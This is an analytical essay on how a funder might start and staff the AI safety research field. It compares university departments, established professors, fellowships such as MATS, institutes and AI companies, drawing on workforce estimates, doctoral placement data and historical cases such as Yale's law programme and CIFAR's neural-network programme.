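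Participants in the Yale programme did go on to influence legal scholarship. Six of them were among the nine scholars who convened the first Critical Legal Studies conference in 1977. That movement attacked the liberal view of law that the programme had promised to export. The programme failed to found the field described in its grant proposal, but it worked fairly well as a meeting place for young scholars. Abel and Trubek were two of the six, so they have some reason to emphasise this later influence.

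In Frickel and Gross's terms, Yale had status and the programme had money, but the people running it had no secure posts. A founder comparing universities should ask who would hold the tenured positions, and whether senior colleagues would keep the programme going if its first director left.

### Neural networks in Canada

People often cite neural networks as a field that grew outside the leading American universities. Geoffrey Hinton moved from the United States to the University of Toronto and in 1987 joined the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which supports groups of researchers at different universities. Most computer scientists were sceptical of neural networks at the time, and funding was intermittent.

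In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which Hinton led for ten years. Its first summer school, held in Toronto in 2005, lasted a week and had 28 participants (Sandusky 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). The school has since trained more than 2,700 people. Hinton, Bengio and another early member, Yann LeCun, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science, for developing deep learning.

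These places were less central than Harvard or Berkeley, but not obscure. Toronto is one of Canada's leading universities, and the early members included LeCun at New York University and Andrew Ng at Stanford. The programme therefore doesn't show that a field can start at the bottom of the hierarchy. It is better evidence that a field can start without a large group in any one department, since its members kept their posts, met regularly and taught students from other universities at the summer school.

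A faculty hiring network would leave out much of what the early members did next, because it doesn't record jobs at companies. Ruslan Salakhutdinov went on to direct AI research at Apple, Max Welling became a vice president at Qualcomm, and Sebastian Seung became head of Samsung Research. Even within universities, the test of five computer science topics found no clear effect of hiring on the spread of deep learning.

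Sandusky wrote the article for CIFAR, so it naturally presents the programme as a cause of the field's success. The programme may have kept a small group together through the lean years, but computers also became much faster and researchers gained far larger training datasets. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network. Other researchers could check a result like that themselves, whatever they thought of the University of Toronto. Scholars of law and economics had no such contest, and a new subject without a public test of its claims probably depends more on the standing of the people and departments that vouch for it.

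## Which groups can start and staff AI safety research

Starting a field means training the people who will teach it, and staffing it means filling its research posts. The Ford and Olin foundations mostly wanted teachers, because the jobs in business education and legal scholarship were in universities. Most full-time AI safety researchers work outside universities, so an organisation can do a lot to staff this field without training professors.

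A funder can back leading computer science departments, strong groups at less prestigious universities, established professors willing to change topics, independent institutes and their fellowships, or AI companies.

### Who works on AI safety now

In 2025 about 600 people worked on technical AI safety and another 500 on governance, policy and advocacy, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). These are full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one. The same author estimated 300 and 100 for 2022.

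The technical figure comes from a list of organisations, so we can sort it by employer. University groups had about 130 of the 604 people (22%). Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta together had 90, and the British government's AI Security Institute had 50. Most of the other 330 or so worked at non-profits and start-ups.

The author guessed the size of each organisation from its website, LinkedIn and publications, and some of the guesses look low. The list gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers, but one reader put its team at more than 40. It gives Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI ten, but a member counted about 18. The list also leaves out most professors who spend part of their time on safety, and nearly all Chinese groups.

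Another reader noticed that the new version had raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the true number of technical researchers might be 50–100% higher than the current estimate, or 900 to 1,200. The inference is weak, because part of the increase came from a simpler model in which each organisation has its present number of staff from the year it was founded.

Data on former students of BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, give a better reason to suspect that the estimate of 1,100 people is an undercount. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit, reports that nearly 1,000 people who took BlueDot courses now have full-time AI safety roles. If only 1,100 people worked in the field, about nine in ten of them would have taken a BlueDot course, which is hard to believe. Either the field is considerably larger than the estimate or BlueDot's figure uses a looser definition of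 a safety role.

### What lists of safety professors can show

Two public lists name professors who work on AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety* had 58 names in November 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Community*, which professors apply to join, has 64 faculty members. Only 19 people are on both lists, and the two lists together name 103 people at 64 institutions.

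| People on either list | Institutions |
|---|---|
| 5 | Berkeley, Oxford |
| 4 | Carnegie Mellon, Princeton, Stanford, Toronto |
| 3 | Cambridge, Chicago, Cornell, Illinois, MIT |
| 2 | Brown, Delft, ETH Zurich, Harvard, Massachusetts (Amherst), Michigan, New York University, Northeastern, Texas (Austin) |
| 1 | 44 others |

Of the 103 people listed, 41 are at eleven universities, and 44 are the only person listed at their institution. The lists show where people work, not where they trained, so we can't infer a prestige hierarchy from them. The counts also depend on who chose the names. For example, Carnegie Mellon has one person on the 80,000 Hours list and four on the other.

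Neither list includes anyone at a university in mainland China. Yet Tsinghua University produced 588 AI safety articles between 2019 and 2024, second only to Carnegie Mellon's 646, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page. Both lists place Samuel Bowman at New York University, but his alignment group there closed in 2024, according to the workforce estimate. The Future of Life Institute offers its members funding for graduate students and postdocs, so some professors may have joined mainly for the money.

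The small overlap roughly indicates how many names are missing. If each list were a random sample of the same population, it would number about 58 × 64 / 19, or 195. Well-known professors are more likely to be on both lists, which lowers the estimate, but the lists also use different criteria, which raises it. A couple of hundred is a reasonable guess for the countries the lists cover.

The 103 professors on the lists probably graduate well under 200 doctoral students a year. The median computing department awarded about 0.45 doctorates per tenure-track professor in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*. At that rate, the 103 would graduate about 46 students a year, some of whom would have worked on other subjects. Professors with large AI groups may graduate more students each year, so 46 may be too low.

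Such a list is therefore useful for finding a supervisor or someone to fund. A funder still has to ask each professor how much of the group's work is on safety, whether the group has room for more students, and how long the professor plans to stay.

### Leading computer science departments

Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley each produced between 412 and 646 safety articles in six years. The Emerging Technology Observatory defines the subject broadly (its figures imply about 56,000 articles worldwide), so much of this work may have little to do with the risks a particular funder cares about. The two lists name 20 people at these four universities and Princeton.

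The main argument for relying on leading departments to start the field is that they can grant doctorates and their graduates become professors at other universities. Figures on doctorates suggest that professors come from a narrower set of universities than doctoral graduates do. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, American universities awarded about 6,030 doctorates in software subjects related to AI in 2024. The ten largest producers awarded 1,182 of them, about a fifth, whereas 18 departments had trained half of the computer science professors on the 2011–12 roster. This comparison is rough because the subjects and years differ.

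Even so, the 20 listed professors would train few new professors. If they work in departments with a replacement ratio of 3, they will train about 60 over their careers, or fewer than two a year. The other objection is that companies will hire most of their students.

#### How many doctoral graduates go to industry

In the United States and Canada, 362 new AI doctoral graduates took jobs in industry, universities or government in 2022, and 442 did in 2024. Industry hired 280 of them (77%) in 2022 and 288 (65%) in 2024, while university hires rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI concludes that these figures cast doubt on the idea of an academic "brain drain". In its summary, it also describes industry's share as flat, but the share fell while the number of industry hires barely changed.

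The 2025 figures for all computing doctorates suggest the change may not last. Among departments that reported every year, industry's share rose from 54.8% in 2024 to 61.4% in 2025, while the academic share fell from 40.1% to 33.1%. The AI figures stop at 2024, when industry's share of all computing doctorates was the lowest since at least 2022.

Across all American departments in the 2025 survey, industry hired 935 of the 1,515 graduates whose jobs were known (61.7%). Departments did not know what another 578 were doing, so the true share could be between 45% and 72%. Daniel Larremore, one of the researchers who mapped faculty hiring, told Undark (2025) that the AI boom had created a lot of demand in industry for computer science graduates.

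Not all of the 145 AI graduates who went to universities became professors. In the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, only 17% of 218 assistant professors hired in 2025 came straight from a doctorate, while 38% had been postdocs and 34% came from other universities.

Losing graduates to industry matters a great deal for starting a field but much less for staffing one, because a student who joins a company's safety team still fills a research post, which may be what the funder wanted. Established professors seem to leave for industry less often than one would expect from the news. In 2025, 7.5% of departures from computing departments were to industry, compared with 39% for retirement and 38% for other academic jobs. No separate figure exists for professors who work on AI safety, and companies probably compete harder for them.

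There are openings for graduates who want to teach. Computing departments tried to hire 388 assistant professors in 2025 and hired 303. Among departments with unfilled posts of any kind, 46% said the main reason was that candidates had turned them down, and 21% that they had found nobody suitable. But the number of tenure-track professors fell at every rank that year. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports that new computer science doctoral enrolments also fell by 15%, which will mean fewer graduates in the early 2030s.

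### Strong groups at less prestigious universities

David Bau's interpretability group at Northeastern University, which studies how neural networks work internally, had 12 people in the 2025 workforce estimate. Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley had nine, so a good group can grow outside the usual top ten. Of the 103 people listed, 44 are the only one at their institution. They include professors at Columbia and Wisconsin–Madison, but most work at universities with less influence over hiring.

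These groups can grant doctorates. What they lack is a record of placing graduates as professors.

A university's record of placing graduates in faculty jobs hardly matters for staffing safety research. Students who have learned to test models for dangerous behaviour can do the same work at an institute or a company wherever they earned their doctorate, provided that employers judge the work itself. An extra grant may also make more difference at a university with few other sources of money than at Stanford, where the professor might have found the money anyway. Manne's success at George Mason suggests that a willing administration can matter more than the university's rank.

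A postdoc offers graduates of little-known departments a second chance at a faculty career. More than twice as many new assistant professors come from postdocs as come straight from a doctorate, so these graduates have time to work with someone hiring committees trust. A funder could pay for a two-year postdoc in a leading department as part of the original doctoral grant. Nobody has tested whether this would work, and the simulated fellowship for computer scientists brought only a small gain.

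Relying on a department's only AI safety professor is also risky, because the students may have nobody to supervise them if that person leaves. It would be a mistake to fund five doctoral places there without first asking who would take over.

### Established professors who change topic

Existing researchers are already taking up AI safety on a large scale, at least in their publications. AI safety's share of the papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, according to a count that used a language model to classify papers by title and abstract. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a visible link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of 954 in 2026.

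The other 804 papers came from people with no such link, apart from a few whose links the count missed. This suggests that most of the recent growth has come from the wider field of machine learning. The figure isn't a count of professors who changed topic, because some of these people were company staff or students who had never worked on anything else.

A professor who changes topic already has a secure post, a laboratory and the right to supervise doctorates. The professor's current students can switch too, and some will graduate within two or three years. Supporting professors who switch is therefore the most attractive option for a funder who wants teachers quickly. The funder can also choose professors in departments with high replacement ratios, instead of waiting for those departments to advertise a post.

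The weakness is that professors can relabel their existing work as safety research without changing it. Interpretability (657 papers), alignment training (457) and defences against adversarial inputs (298) were the largest topics among the 2,328 safety papers from 2019 to 2026. Much of this work overlaps with ordinary machine learning, so outsiders can take it up easily. Only nine were about control, which means preventing a model from causing harm even if it is trying to.

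A funder can check whether a professor has really shifted toward AI safety by looking at what they have given up for it. Moving two doctoral students onto safety and starting to teach a course on it is much stronger evidence of commitment than publishing one paper and adding a paragraph to a website. Grants could pay for the first student immediately and for further students only after the group has published on the topic.

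### Institutes and fellowships

Fellowships train far more people than universities do. 80,000 Hours reports that the field-building organisations Kairos and Constellation estimate that about 2,000 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, and about 300 will complete other kinds. Some estimates are as high as 2,500. That is at least 40 times the number of doctorates the listed professors would produce in a year at the median rate.

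MATS, among the best known of these programmes, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. Each cohort has about 120 fellows and about 100 mentors, and about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 (MATS, 2026). The winter 2023–24 cohort had 63 scholars and 20 mentors.

Independent institutes and fellowships cannot normally grant the doctorates that future professors need, but they can send people to doctoral programmes. MATS reported that of 36 scholars who stayed on for an extension of a 2024 programme, 22% were pursuing a doctorate by December of that year. Another 33% were doing independent research, 6% were at technical safety organisations and 17% had not found a job.

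The main argument for fellowships is that they are fast. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which helps students start university groups, writes that top students often go from vague interest to a full-time job within 6 to 12 months. A fellowship is also a low-commitment way for both sides to find out whether someone is suited to research before starting a five-year doctorate.

But the number of fellows has outgrown the number of jobs. If the technical workforce keeps growing by 21% a year, as it did between 2010 and 2025, it will add about 127 jobs in a year to the 604 it had in 2025. There would be about 16 research fellows for each new job. The workforce estimate may be too low, and some people complete more than one fellowship, but correcting for either would still leave far more fellows than new jobs.

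Past placement rates are a poor guide to future ones. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found a similar average rate across several fellowships, with most of those who stayed in the field working at non-profits. That analysis covered only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, who are probably the ones proudest of it. If 80% of 2,000 research fellows stayed, the 1,600 newcomers would outnumber everyone who worked in the field in 2025. Unless employers expand very quickly, the rate will have to fall.

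Organisations struggle to find senior researchers who can supervise junior ones, and a fellowship of a few months can't train people to do this. Such fellowships rely on mentors from universities, companies and institutes, so they can increase the supply of junior researchers only as long as somebody else trains the mentors. A funder with money for one more programme might do better to pay experienced fellows to spend several years learning to run a group.

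### AI companies

The 2025 estimate gives Anthropic 40 technical safety researchers, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta five. These figures are probably too low, partly because many employees work on safety only some of the time.

Google produced 363 safety articles between 2019 and 2024, fewer than Berkeley. Google's articles received about 200 citations each, compared with 90 for Carnegie Mellon's, perhaps because they were better or because anything from Google receives attention. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six leading American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Only 1,178 of them (12%) were about safety and reliability.

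Companies have the strongest models, a lot of computing power and salaries that no university can match. A safety researcher there can test a method on an unreleased model and persuade colleagues to use the method. A company may be the only realistic place to do research that depends on this access.

A company cannot grant a doctorate, and it recruits people who might otherwise have taught. But its staff do some teaching. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of the 2,328 conference papers on safety and led only 42 of those 107. On many of the other 65, they were probably advising students or fellows elsewhere. A company that let its senior researchers spend a day a week supervising doctoral students could help start the field as well as staff it.

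The main objection to relying on companies is that they decide what their employees study and publish. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found no papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024 on controlling untrusted models, or on risks from interactions between AI systems. The subject moves fast, so these findings may be outdated. University researchers have not filled the gap either, judging by the nine conference papers on control. A funder who wants work on a neglected topic has to fund that topic specifically, wherever the researcher works.

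Companies' priorities can also shift. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found that safety research made up a falling share of Anthropic's publications. The analysis counts every publication equally, regardless of length or importance, so it is weak evidence of a change in effort. Outsiders cannot check properly because they don't see how many people work on each project or what the company chooses not to publish.

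### Whether fellowships and companies copy the university hierarchy

If fellowships and companies recruit from the same few universities as faculty hiring committees do, relying on them will not open the field to people from other universities. No published study seems to have measured whether they do so in AI safety. MATS has reported its alumni's highest degrees (40% bachelor's, 40% master's and 20% doctorates), but these figures don't show which universities granted them.

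There are reasons to expect AI safety to copy some of the university prestige hierarchy. In a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, the most common influence on their careers was involvement in a university group. Only 37 of the top 100 American universities have an AI safety group, according to the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, and the three it singles out as strong sources of talent are at MIT, Harvard and Berkeley. MATS began as a part-time project run by Stanford students.

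Some of this would be easy to change. The Initiative's list of universities that need a group includes New York University, Northeastern, Pennsylvania, Johns Hopkins, the University of California, Davis, and William & Mary. The two lists of professors name eight people at these six universities, so students there could already have a local supervisor and may not know it.

Measuring the hierarchy would require data on the universities of all applicants and fellows, because leading universities may also supply most of the applicants. Few companies publish who applied, so Stanford HAI's counts of doctorates by university could serve as a baseline for them.

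MATS could also run the same hidden-name trial that would test hiring committees. MATS says that in 2026 it replaced separate reviews by each research group with a central review, whose first stage includes a screen graded by a language model. Suppose a third of the 2,200 applicants came from leading universities, and MATS hid the university's name in half of those applicants' files. If 10% advanced to the next stage with the name hidden, one round would have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage only if at least 17% advanced with the name visible. Detecting a smaller effect would take several rounds, which a fellowship could finish in a few years.

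### Whether academia is too slow

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A doctoral student who starts in autumn 2027 will be about six months into the degree by then and will graduate in about 2032.

The table shows how soon each kind of investment could produce results if a funder acted in early 2027. It assumes a five-year doctorate and the average wait of 5.4 years between a doctorate and a first tenure-track job.

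| Investment | First new research | First new doctorate | First new professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company or institute hires a researcher | 2027 | None | None |
| A fellowship trains a newcomer, who then starts a doctorate in 2028 | 2027 | 2033 | 2039 |
| An established professor moves current students onto safety | 2027–28 | 2029 | 2035 |
| An existing safety group admits a new student in autumn 2027 | 2028–29 | 2032 | 2038 |
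| A department hires a new professor, who starts in autumn 2028 | 2028–29 | 2033 | 2039 |

The argument against relying on academia is that the most important decisions may come before any of these new professors are hired. If AI systems can do most safety research by 2028, the methods that people develop before then will shape how those systems are built and supervised. A funder who believes this should give priority to researchers who can start at once over training professors.

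OpenAI may miss its target date. But even if automation did not arrive until 2034, a programme that produces its first professors in 2038 would be too late to help prepare for it.

The table also makes universities look slower than they are. Doctoral students do research long before they graduate, so a new student may publish something useful within two years. The long delay affects the training of teachers much more than it affects research.

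Automated research could also increase the need for people who can judge it. If companies' AI systems produce thousands of safety results, somebody has to decide which ones are sound, and the companies have an interest in the answer. A tenured professor can dispute a company's safety claims without losing their job. Professors also train regulators, journalists and future company staff, who will need to understand such claims even if they never do research.

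This is a good argument for independent experts, but a critic who is needed in 2028 must be nearly trained by now. The argument therefore supports hiring postdocs and bringing established professors into the field more than it supports founding a doctoral programme.

A group can also be independent without belonging to a university. In the 2025 estimate, the non-profit METR had 31 people testing AI models and the AI Security Institute had 50. A donor or a government can close such groups, but belonging to a university does not by itself prevent closure either, since Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024. Tenure is what protects a critic, and the directors of Yale's law and modernisation programme did not have it.

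Professors can depend on companies too, for grants, computing power, access to models or a second salary. A funder who wants independent critics should ask about all of these, and may have to pay for the computing.

Delay greatly affects how universities compare with fellowships, but hardly affects how they compare with each other. Ten founders at leading departments, with a replacement ratio of 3, would train 30 professors, while ten at departments with a ratio of 0.5 would train five. If a funder thinks there is a 30% chance that human teachers of AI safety will still matter in the late 2030s, the 30 count as nine and the five as 1.5. The leading departments are still six times ahead, but both groups are worth much less relative to a researcher who can start in 2027.

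### Choosing among the groups

1. **Decide what is scarce and when it is needed.** For research before 2029, consider institutes, companies and professors who already have students. For teachers in the 2030s, only universities can grant the doctorates. Junior researchers are already plentiful, so pay for more of them only if there are jobs or mentors waiting.

2. **Find people before choosing universities.** Start with the two public lists, then add the authors of recent papers on the topic, including authors in China. Remove anyone who has left for a company or does not supervise students. For each person who remains, record how much of their recent work is on safety and whether their post is secure.

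3. **Compare departments by where their graduates go.** Use the replacement ratio in computer science, or in whichever field would employ the students. If two candidates are about equally good, choose the one in the department with the higher ratio. If the better one is in a weaker department, fund that person anyway and add money for a postdoc elsewhere.

4. **Look for a cheap missing piece.** A professor without a student group on campus may need an organiser. A good group with no well-placed coauthors may need a visiting post, and a tenured convert may need only one funded student to begin.

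5. **Protect some independent posts.** Spend part of the money on people who can publish criticism of AI companies without risking their salary or their access to computing. Prefer tenured professors where there are any, and give institutes grants that last several years.

6. **Keep records of everyone who applied.** Note where each applicant trained, who received money and what both groups were doing two and five years later. Olin had no such comparison group for its Yale fellows.
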